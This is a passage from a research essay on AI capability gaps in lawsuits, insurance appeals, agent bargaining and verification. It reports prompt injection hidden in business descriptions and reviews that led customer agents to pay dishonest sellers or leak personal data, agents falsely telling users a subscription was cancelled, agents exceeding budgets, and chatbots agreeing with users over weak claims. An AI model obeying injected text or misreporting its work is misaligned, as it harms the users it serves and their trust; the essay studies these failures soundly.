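Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI. The upward trend is therefore probably real, even if the exact percentages are off. But someone who used AI to write a complaint might have gone to court without it. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, about 35% of the self-represented lawsuits filed since ChatGPT's release are in excess of the earlier average. Yet the share of complaints that looked AI-written rose by only about 10 percentage points in the two kinds of case whose text Cohen-Sasson examined. Either this measure misses a lot of AI use, or something else brought many of these people to court. AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise, but nobody yet knows how much.

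### Polished complaints and poor results

Shah and Levy found that outcomes barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and self-represented people still won fewer than 1%. But the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 because there were more cases. The data don't show what people received from settling, but some may have gained something they wouldn't have had without filing.

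Cohen-Sasson identified complaints that looked AI-written by combining measures of how much sentence length varied, how often words typical of AI appeared, and how varied the vocabulary was. These complaints cited more law than others filed in the same period, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4, but did no better.

| Closed cases | Looked AI-written | Did not |
|---|---|---|
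| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

We can conclude almost nothing from the last row, which compares 3 wins out of 47 with 28 out of 333. The difference in dismissals is statistically significant, but timing could explain part of it. AI use rose throughout the period, so flagged cases tend to be newer, and many cases were still open when the data ended. Suppose half of all lawsuits end in dismissal after six months and the rest settle after eighteen. Among lawsuits filed eight months ago, every closed case would be a dismissal, even though lawsuits from that month are no weaker than older ones. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same time to finish, and they find a much smaller change.

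AI may also change which claims get filed. When writing a complaint took weeks, or a lawyer had to agree to take the case, many people with weak claims gave up. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI removes this filter, and that chatbots make the problem worse by agreeing with their users. If so, AI could improve every individual complaint while the average case gets weaker. Neither study can rule this out, because neither observed the same claim with and without AI. Flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people new to the data (79% compared with 70%), who may know less about which claims succeed.

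Good writing also has limits. A federal complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and a model can't supply facts that the plaintiff doesn't have. Judges already have to read complaints from people without lawyers generously, and they often overlook technical defects, so fixing those defects gains little. In the contest formulas described earlier, the merits count for a lot and the quality of the prose has low decisiveness.

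AI can still help someone with a case worth hearing. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 that about 80 lawyers and organizations wouldn't take his discrimination claims against four universities. He and his son used AI to sue, and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. AI can also hurt a good case. A defense lawyer described a plaintiff who he thought would have won something with a lawyer. She filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI, until the court threw the case out.

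None of these studies recorded which model people used, so they can't show whether a frontier model would have done better than a cheap one. A stronger model might help most by advising someone to drop a weak claim or file a shorter complaint, if it gives that advice even when it would disappoint the user.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases with AI-generated errors in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The numbers come from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which includes only errors that someone noticed, so some of the increase may reflect judges checking more carefully. People without lawyers were responsible for the errors in about 60% of the cases.

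An analysis of 3,609 of these errors found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A program can catch most invented citations by looking up each one in a database of court decisions, which doesn't require a capable model. Catching a misdescribed case is harder because it requires reading the decision and understanding what the court decided. A better model would probably help more with these errors, although describing the case accurately won't fix an argument that depends on misdescribing it.

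Even when filing is cheap, someone who can't check an AI tool's output can end up worse off than if they had never sued. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes an Australian tribunal that ordered a former supermarket employee to pay AUD 1,230 in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have realized was bound to fail. Much of the recent growth in filings at Australia's Federal Court comes from people appealing after a loss elsewhere, and the loser in that court often has to pay the other side's costs.

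California has responded by requiring lawyers, from January 2027, to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated citations and to disclose AI use in court filings, according to Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026). These duties won't apply to people who represent themselves, who make most of the reported errors. A court could help them more by checking every citation against a database when a document is filed and telling the filer which ones it can't find.

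### AI in legal aid offices

Legal aid offices give free help to people who can't afford a lawyer, but turn many away because they have too few staff. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2024) gave 91 legal aid professionals access to paid AI tools for up to two months. About 90% said the tools made them more productive, and 75% intended to keep using them. Participants who were also given extra support, such as examples of useful tasks and office hours with experts, reported better results.

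These are participants' own impressions, and the study didn't follow what happened to their clients, but it suggests that staff training can matter as much as the tool. A legal aid lawyer can also turn away a hopeless claim or notice a citation that looks wrong, which the self-represented plaintiff's chatbot doesn't do. If AI saves that lawyer an hour on each case, the office may be able to help someone who would otherwise file alone.

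### How a health insurance appeal works

US health insurers can refuse to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization) or to pay for it afterwards. In most private plans, a patient has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. The insurer must answer within 72 hours if the case is urgent, within 30 days if the patient is still waiting for care, and within 60 days if they have already received it. If the insurer refuses again and the dispute involves medical judgment, the patient usually has four months to request external review by an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer.

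Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people on Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. If a plan upholds its own denial, it has to send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask.

The rates below come from two reports by the health policy organization KFF (2025) and one by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2023). Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and marketplace plans are health insurance that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act.

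| Type of plan | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 6.4% of authorization requests | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2019 | 12.5% of authorization requests | 11% | 36% |
| Marketplace, 2023 | 19% of in-network claims | Under 1% | 44% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the marketplace figures cover bills for care, while the others cover requests made before care. Employer plans, which insure more people than any of these, don't publish similar figures.

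The inspector general's 2022 review of a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, appealed or not, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's own coverage rules. This is a better estimate of how often denials are wrong than the 82% figure from appeals, because patients and doctors tend to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in a record that was missing the first time.

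Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Suppose 13% of those denials, or about 416,000, were wrong. Insurers overturned about 306,000 denials on appeal, so roughly 110,000 wrong denials would have stood even if every overturned denial had been wrong. The real number is probably higher, since some appeals succeeded just by supplying a missing record.

### Tools that write the appeal

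Claimable and Counterforce Health use AI to write appeals for patients. A Claimable user uploads the denial letter and answers questions about their condition and the treatments they have tried. The software compares the insurer's stated reason with the plan's policy, medical research and earlier appeal decisions, then drafts a letter that includes the patient's own story. After the patient checks the letter, Claimable sends it to the insurer, for about $40. Counterforce Health also analyzes the denial letter and the policy, searches for supporting research and drafts a letter for the patient or doctor to edit. It is free for patients.

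Both companies report that most of their appeals succeed, and Claimable has put its rate at around 80%, but neither has published a comparison with similar patients who wrote their own letters. An 80% success rate would be impressive for marketplace plans but ordinary for Medicare Advantage. Claimable also focuses on particular treatments and may have chosen ones for which appeals tend to succeed.

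The main benefit would come from getting more people to appeal, so the tools could do a lot of good without winning more often than people do by themselves. If the tools doubled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals and the new ones succeeded only half as often as the old, insurers would overturn about 150,000 more denials a year.

Appealing a health insurance denial may not require a frontier model. The denial letter gives the reason, the policy gives the standard and the medical record gives the facts. A weaker model that has all three may write a better appeal than a stronger one that has only the letter. The model still has to avoid inventing a medical study, which could make the reviewer distrust the patient. Nobody seems to have tested how often appeals succeed with models of different strengths.

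### Insurers and hospitals use AI too

Insurers automated denials before patients had AI tools for appealing them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests. Even simple software of this kind can save an insurer money if it makes denying a claim easier than appealing the denial.

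In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that the company used a model called nH Predict to cut off nursing care too early. They say the model's error rate is above 90%, because that share of appealed denials was reversed. As with the Medicare Advantage figures, the reversal rate for appealed denials is not the error rate for all denials. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions.

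Hospitals and doctors also use AI to write authorization requests, choose billing codes and draft appeals. Insurers complain that this software corrects mistakes but also finds more to bill for, and they respond with software that checks the bills. This contest over money is a relative task. A patient doesn't necessarily benefit when the hospital wins, because some disputes are only about how much the insurer pays for treatment the patient has already had.

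### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. If a company recommends refusing a request, a qualified clinician must make the decision. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

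The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. Medicare adjusts these payments for the quality of the companies' work, which weakens their incentive to refuse valid requests but doesn't remove it. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, appeals overturned fewer than 10% of all denials. If patients and doctors appealed WISeR's refusals as rarely, more than 90% would stand whether or not they were correct, so payments would have to depend heavily on checks of refusals that nobody had appealed.

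### Why cheap appeals should help more than cheap lawsuits

A patient whose insurer denies coverage often has a good case that nobody has looked at properly. The doctor has already said the treatment is necessary, and a written policy sets out what the plan covers. The main obstacle is filing the appeal, and a patient who doesn't file is almost certain to lose. A federal plaintiff also has to file, but must then prove that the defendant broke the law, usually against an opponent who fights the case. AI can improve how a lawsuit is written, but good writing doesn't make up for a weak case.

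A person also risks less by appealing than by suing. An appeal takes little time or money and can't make the denial worse, so a patient with a 20% chance of getting a $5,000 treatment has good reason to spend an hour on one. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file, unless the court waives the fee, and may take months.

A debt collection defendant who loses by default is in much the same position as the patient, so the difference isn't simply between insurers and courts. The federal data mostly cover people who start lawsuits, and may be a poor guide to how much AI could help people defending themselves.

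The evidence on insurance is also weaker in that the reversal rates in the table mostly reflect appeals that people wrote without AI, whereas researchers have followed federal lawsuits through the years when AI use grew. The rates show room for improvement, but not that AI has produced any or that reversals will stay common if many more people appeal.

### When refusals become as cheap as appeals

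Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials before any neutral decider sees them. Some probably give in because a proper answer would take a clinician's time. If AI could write a detailed refusal for a few cents, they would lose this reason. The patient's AI could reply, but more letters wouldn't help if the insurer had already decided to refuse.

How many patients win then depends on how their cases reach the independent reviewer. Suppose 100 patients have good cases, the insurer refuses all of their internal appeals, and the reviewer would side with 80 of them. If the insurer has to forward every case, as in Medicare Advantage, 80 patients win after a delay. If patients have to apply again and half of them give up, only about 40 win. Patients could avoid much of this loss even if their AI model isn't as good as the insurer's, either with a tool that files the second appeal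 automatically or under a rule that extends automatic forwarding to other plans.

The reviewer could then become the bottleneck. Insurers generally pay for external reviews of private plans, which gives them some reason not to deny every claim, and lawmakers could add a penalty for each denial a reviewer overturns. Federal courts have no equivalent. Shah and Levy worry that both sides will keep filing more documents without resolving more disputes, and government agencies will face more lawsuits than they can answer. Overloaded reviewers and judges would give people with good cases less protection.

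## Bargaining between agents of unequal strength

When someone haggles over a used car or a freelance fee, no judge or reviewer corrects a bad deal. The Elo formula gives a chance of winning, but bargaining usually divides something between the two sides. A weaker AI agent is therefore more likely to get its user a worse price than to lose outright.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how an AI agent should negotiate for them. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking back with anyone.

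Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The deals in the mixed markets were not carried out.

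People completed about two more deals when Opus bargained for them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. If the two effects add up, an item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

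Participants didn't seem to notice which model had represented them. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus's results could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so this is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Participants could also see the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas an ordinary seller whose agent gets $38 for a bike would never learn that another agent could have got $65.

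The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice and not haggle. A business that depends on its profits might bargain much harder. The price comparison also covers only completed deals, so it may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at picking opportunities. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in people believing the better one is worth paying for.

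### Who needs the better model, the buyer or the seller

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses, in a simulation. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers measured the result by the price reduction rate:

(retail price − final price)/retail price.

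A Toyota Camry in the dataset had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. A sale at $25,000 would be a 7.4% reduction, and the seller would lose money on any reduction above 20%.

One study compared six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers tested. Across model families, however, scores on a test of general knowledge predicted bargaining ability much better than size did (a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.53), so a new small model may bargain better than an old large one.

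The seller's model affected the price reduction much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average reduction by up to 14.9 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points. GPT-3.5 was the weakest bargainer in the study, but the pattern was similar in the negotiations with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one. The last column of the table applies the average reductions from the DeepSeek-R1 negotiations to the Camry.

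| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price reduction | Price of the Camry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $25,350 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $26,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $22,310 |

A buyer who used GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1 would pay about $840 more. A seller who did the same would get about $3,000 less, which is most of the profit on the car.

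In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues' agents started from a known retail price, which a second-hand bike doesn't have. A competent seller can refuse to go far below the retail price, while a weak seller gives in to almost any buyer. The models in Project Deal were also closer in ability, since both belonged to the same generation. The symmetry may also be partly luck, since Anthropic's figures are consistent with an advantage of anywhere from about $0.30 to $5 for Opus sellers and from about $0.50 to $4.40 for Opus buyers.

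A third study suggests that the seller's model matters more, though by a smaller margin. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a manufacturer and a retailer agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. The table shows the buyer's share of the two sides' combined profit.

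| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Changing the seller's model moved the buyer's share by 7 to 14 points, and changing the buyer's model moved it by 3 to 10. A buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller gained only 2.7 points by upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2.

This is fairly good news for a customer with a cheap model buying from a well-equipped company. It is less reassuring for people who sell to companies, such as a freelancer quoting a fee or someone trading in a car. Workers also sell their labor, but none of these studies tested pay negotiations.

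### Patience and other sources of bargaining power

A model's general ability doesn't always predict how well it bargains, so someone who chose a bargaining agent from a general ranking could easily choose badly. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's flagship model, but it kept only 27% of the combined profit when it sold to the flagship models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when each sold to the other two flagships.

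The ability to wait mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round of talks. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the profit when delay hurt the seller more, and about 26% when it hurt the buyer more. That 40-point difference is more than twice the largest difference in the table above. Similarly, a tenant who has to move by Friday may lose more from being in a hurry than from having a weak model.

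Agents don't always use the bargaining power their users have, though. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task usually settled at the midpoint, $230,000. The paper also varied how urgently each agent's user needed a deal and what alternatives they had. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $235,000 whether buyers were competing for the house or the seller was desperate to sell. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, it was $225,000 in both situations.

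Shah and colleagues described each side's position in words, while Liang and Xu gave their agents numbers and a payoff formula. This may explain why bargaining power had little effect in the first study and patience had a large effect in the second. Even with the numbers, agents gained less from their advantage than theory predicts. AI buyers who were much more patient than the seller took 71% of the profit, compared with about 91% for a perfectly rational buyer. A user with a good offer from elsewhere should probably give the agent an exact price at which to walk away, instead of just mentioning the offer.

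Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only four small OpenAI models, each negotiating only against itself. If a model is equally good as a buyer and as a seller, the price it reaches with itself can't show how good it is. The other three studies paired different models, and in all three the more capable model usually did better.

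### When the other side manipulates the agent

A company that can mislead a customer's agent doesn't have to out-bargain it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents looked for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding fake instructions to the customer's model in a business description.

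Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, although a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are now old, and today's cheap models may resist the same tricks. But a dishonest business can invent new ones, so resistance to manipulation may be a better reason than bargaining skill to pay for a stronger model.

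An agent's capability matters even when prices are fixed. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), agents book and buy things for a user at fixed prices, through a platform that serves its own interests. An agent succeeds only if it makes the right choice, shares no unnecessary personal details, asks for permission where the user requires it, stays within its authority and reports honestly on what it did. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off or set low. Success rates ranged from 2% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 82% for Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a modest server. The much larger gpt-oss-120B succeeded 53% of the time. Liu didn't test any closed frontier models, so we don't know how much better they would have done.

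Requests for data did the most harm. When a form had two extra fields marked "recommended", the share of attempts in which agents sent the provider an unnecessary personal detail rose from 2.4% to 58%. When reviews contained instructions for AI assistants to include certain personal details in their booking, agents included at least one of those details 41% of the time. Sponsored listings and countdown timers had little effect, perhaps because the user had given the agent a clear rule to take the cheapest option that met the requirements.

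Clear instructions also helped when agents tried to cancel a subscription and the platform offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted 168 times, all in attempts by four weaker models. In 184 of the 440 attempts that failed to cancel, the agent told the user it had succeeded, so the user would unknowingly keep paying for the service.

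### How people could protect themselves without a better model

Liu tested a filter and several sets of instructions on two of the models, and none raised success by more than nine points. None of these studies tested whether fixed prices, comparison shopping, collective bargaining or spending limits in code would protect people with weaker agents, but their results give some idea of what might work.

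Fixed prices prevent a stronger model from getting a better price for the same item, but someone has to decide what the price should be. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, even GPT-3.5 got an average of 3% off the retail price when it bought from DeepSeek-R1. Buyers using GPT-3.5 would have paid more if every seller had to charge the retail price, unless competition or a regulator had lowered it. Fixed prices are therefore most promising where a regulator can set a fair price, as with some utility bills.

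Comparison shopping can save a customer more than a better model would. Suppose sellers' offers for an item are spread evenly between $90 and $110. A single offer averages $100, the lowest of three averages $95, and the lowest of nine averages $92. Getting three offers instead of one saves an average of 5%, which is more than buyers lost by using GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1 against a strong seller.

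An agent has to compare offers to benefit from having several, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace often didn't. They took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. They also chose worse when they had longer lists of businesses. Customers represented by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 44% less value when it had 100 search results instead of three.

An ordinary program could make the agent wait until it has three offers and pick the cheapest one that meets the user's requirements. Bansal and colleagues defined the best possible result in their market by a similar choice, although they assumed complete and accurate information about every business. The model would only have to check facts, such as whether a restaurant has parking. A fake award wouldn't affect the choice, though a lie about parking still could. Comparison shopping doesn't help a customer who has only one possible supplier,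 and it helps less if competing sellers use the same pricing software and make similar offers.

Collective bargaining would let people share the cost of a strong agent. If 1,000 households each pay $600 a year for broadband, a 2% discount saves each household $12 a year and the group $12,000. The households could also threaten to leave together, which the provider would take more seriously than one customer's complaint. That threat could matter more than the choice of model, as patience did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. But judging by the agents that sold houses, the group's agent might not use the threat well, so organizers should tell it exactly what discount to insist on. The households would also have to want similar terms. Competition law can restrict agreements among freelancers and other independent sellers to set prices.

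Spending limits work best when ordinary code enforces them. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers' agents never to exceed the budget, but Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in 12% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6%. Even o3, the best bargainer overall, exceeded it in almost 3%. A payment program that rejects any charge above the limit would stop all of these purchases, even if someone had manipulated the model. Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check for businesses. In their main tests, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with less than 1% for the others.

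A spending limit doesn't ensure a good price, and telling the agent the limit can lead to a worse one. Zhu and colleagues' agents bargained less hard when they had a larger budget. Some revealed the budget to the seller and paid more than the retail price. It may therefore be better to keep the real limit in the payment program and give the agent a lower target. Someone willing to pay up to $450 for a bike could set the payment program's limit at $450 and tell the agent to aim for $380, but might lose the bike to another buyer.

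Code can also protect personal details. Liu tried a filter that hid optional form fields, reviews and promotional text from the agent. With Gemma 4 26B, the share of attempts that sent the provider an unnecessary detail fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Overall success rose by only about five points, partly because the agent still ignored its instruction to ask the user before sending details that the service did need. A program could prevent this by storing the details where the model can't read them and releasing each one only when the user approves. It could also check for the platform's confirmation before telling the user a subscription has been cancelled. Liu didn't test either safeguard, but neither depends on how capable the model is.

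## Whether checking is easier than producing

A payment program can reject charges above $450 for a bike without being able to negotiate the price, because it only compares two numbers. A verifier is a person, program or model that judges whether someone else's answer is correct. If most of an overseer's work were as easy as comparing two numbers, a simple verifier could check an institution that uses a far stronger model. Some claims are provably this easy to check, but most claims about institutions are not until someone makes them more precise.

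### Claims that are cheap to check

Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. The gap between finding and checking widens as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method could recover them from the product in a reasonable time on today's machines. Similarly, someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still check a completed one by looking for repeats in each row, column and box.

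Mathematicians can write proofs in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules. A proof is then equally easy to check whether a professor or an unreliable AI model wrote it. People still have to read the theorem to judge whether it states the right requirement. A state could prove that its benefits software never refuses anyone with savings below $3,000, and the proof would be valid even if the state had abolished its savings limit.

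In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" belongs to NP because a completed grid proves that it does. Most experts believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

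The definition covers only "yes" answers. There may be no short way to prove that a Sudoku has no solution. Overseers face a similar imbalance, because they may need only one file to show that an agency broke a rule, but they need to check every file to show that it never did.

In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks questions. Suppose a supplier tells a color-blind inspector that two cans of paint are different colors. The inspector hides the cans, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A supplier who can see a difference can always answer correctly. If the colors are the same, the supplier has to guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The inspector can therefore confirm a difference they can't see.

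These methods work only if the claim is precise and the prover has to supply evidence. An inspector can reject the paint if the supplier refuses to answer, but an agency that ignores a resident's questions may lose nothing.

The claim "This agency treated applicants fairly" is too ambiguous to check. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one district are eligible for a benefit, and 40 of 100 from another. An agency that decides every case correctly will apply the same rule to everyone but approve 60% of applicants from the first district and 40% from the second. People have to decide whether fairness means applying the same rule or having equal approval rates, and a stronger model can't settle that for them. "Every refusal letter sent in March gave a reason" is much easier to check, provided the agency hands over all the letters.

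Even a precise check can test the wrong thing. *Show Your Work* (2026) found that small open models can often extract figures from US companies' financial filings, along with exact quotes that a program can look up. But the program confirms only that the quote is in the filing, so it can miss cases where the model took a real figure from the wrong column or misread thousands as millions.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

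A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A verifier that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

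*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 15 models: GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was used both as a generator, which produces answers, and as a verifier, which judges them. The test set had 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in reasoning about text. The researchers had the correct answers but didn't give them to the verifiers.

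Wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to detect. In math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared generators only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to strong generators failing on harder problems. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer. Strong generators were more likely to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

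A stronger generator can still be the better choice for someone who only wants a right answer. Suppose a weak generator is wrong 40% of the time and a strong one 10%, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects wrong ones at the rates above. Checking would reduce the share of wrong answers from 40% to about 18% for the weak generator, but only from 10% to about 8% for the strong one. If an institution used the strong generator, an overseer who relied on the check to find its mistakes would miss most of them.

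Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognized correct answers. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. This partly removes the advantage of checking over producing. A person can check a completed Sudoku without solving the puzzle, but a model checking an essay-length solution often tries to solve the problem itself.

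More capable verifiers were generally more accurate, but the benefit of extra ability varied. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with ability on problems of medium difficulty, but leveled off at around 65% on hard math problems. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful for filtering answers to very easy or very hard problems, or answers from strong generators, mainly because neither helped much. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also found that, across 14 models, those that invented less in their own writing tended to be better at locating errors in a text.

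Most of Zhou and colleagues' models answered without extended reasoning, and all are now well behind the best models. Two versions of Qwen3 that reasoned at length showed the same main patterns. The mistakes were also unintentional, whereas an institution trying to mislead a verifier could choose which answers to submit, so these rates may be too optimistic for adversarial tasks.

### Checking a claim against a document

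Overseers often have to check whether a document supports a statement, such as whether a council's minutes support a sentence in its press release. Using a stronger model to write the statement doesn't remove the need to check it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the AI company Vectara in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing documents. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

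*MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a tiny model, with 770 million parameters, could do this checking about as accurately as GPT-4, then a frontier model, at one 400th of the cost. The researchers used GPT-4 to create much of the small model's training material. They split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported it only when combined, then turn the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence gave a similar document that no longer supported the claim. From many such pairs, the small model learned to check every part of a claim and to combine information from different sentences.

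A checker that looks only for the general theme can accept a statement that is only partly true. In one of the researchers' examples, an interview guest agrees that airlines can't control the weather but says they can control labor disputes. A summary claimed that experts disagree with the airlines about both, and such a checker would accept it.

Newer small checkers have overtaken MiniCheck. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that also explains its verdicts. On 12 sets of claims, it scored 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens is built on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 56.3 before the specialized training, so that training mattered far more than size. These results come from the developers' own tests.

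By November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the public leaderboard for MiniCheck's benchmark. A decision model chooses between fixed answers and gives a probability for each, instead of writing text. The best had 27 billion parameters and a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, and a 9-billion-parameter model reached 77.8%. These scores are only slightly better than the 77.4% that *HalluGuard* (2025) reports for the larger MiniCheck. The benchmark may be limiting the scores. According to Si and colleagues, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that 9.1% of the items in this benchmark and a related one were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled.

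*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, on 9,852 items. The table shows balanced accuracy for five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with, or goes beyond, a supplied source | 83% | 83% |
| Invented or unsupported facts about the world | 83% | 82% |
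| False statements about the world | 79% | 82% |
| Contradictions within the answer | 73% | 77% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 71% | 79% |

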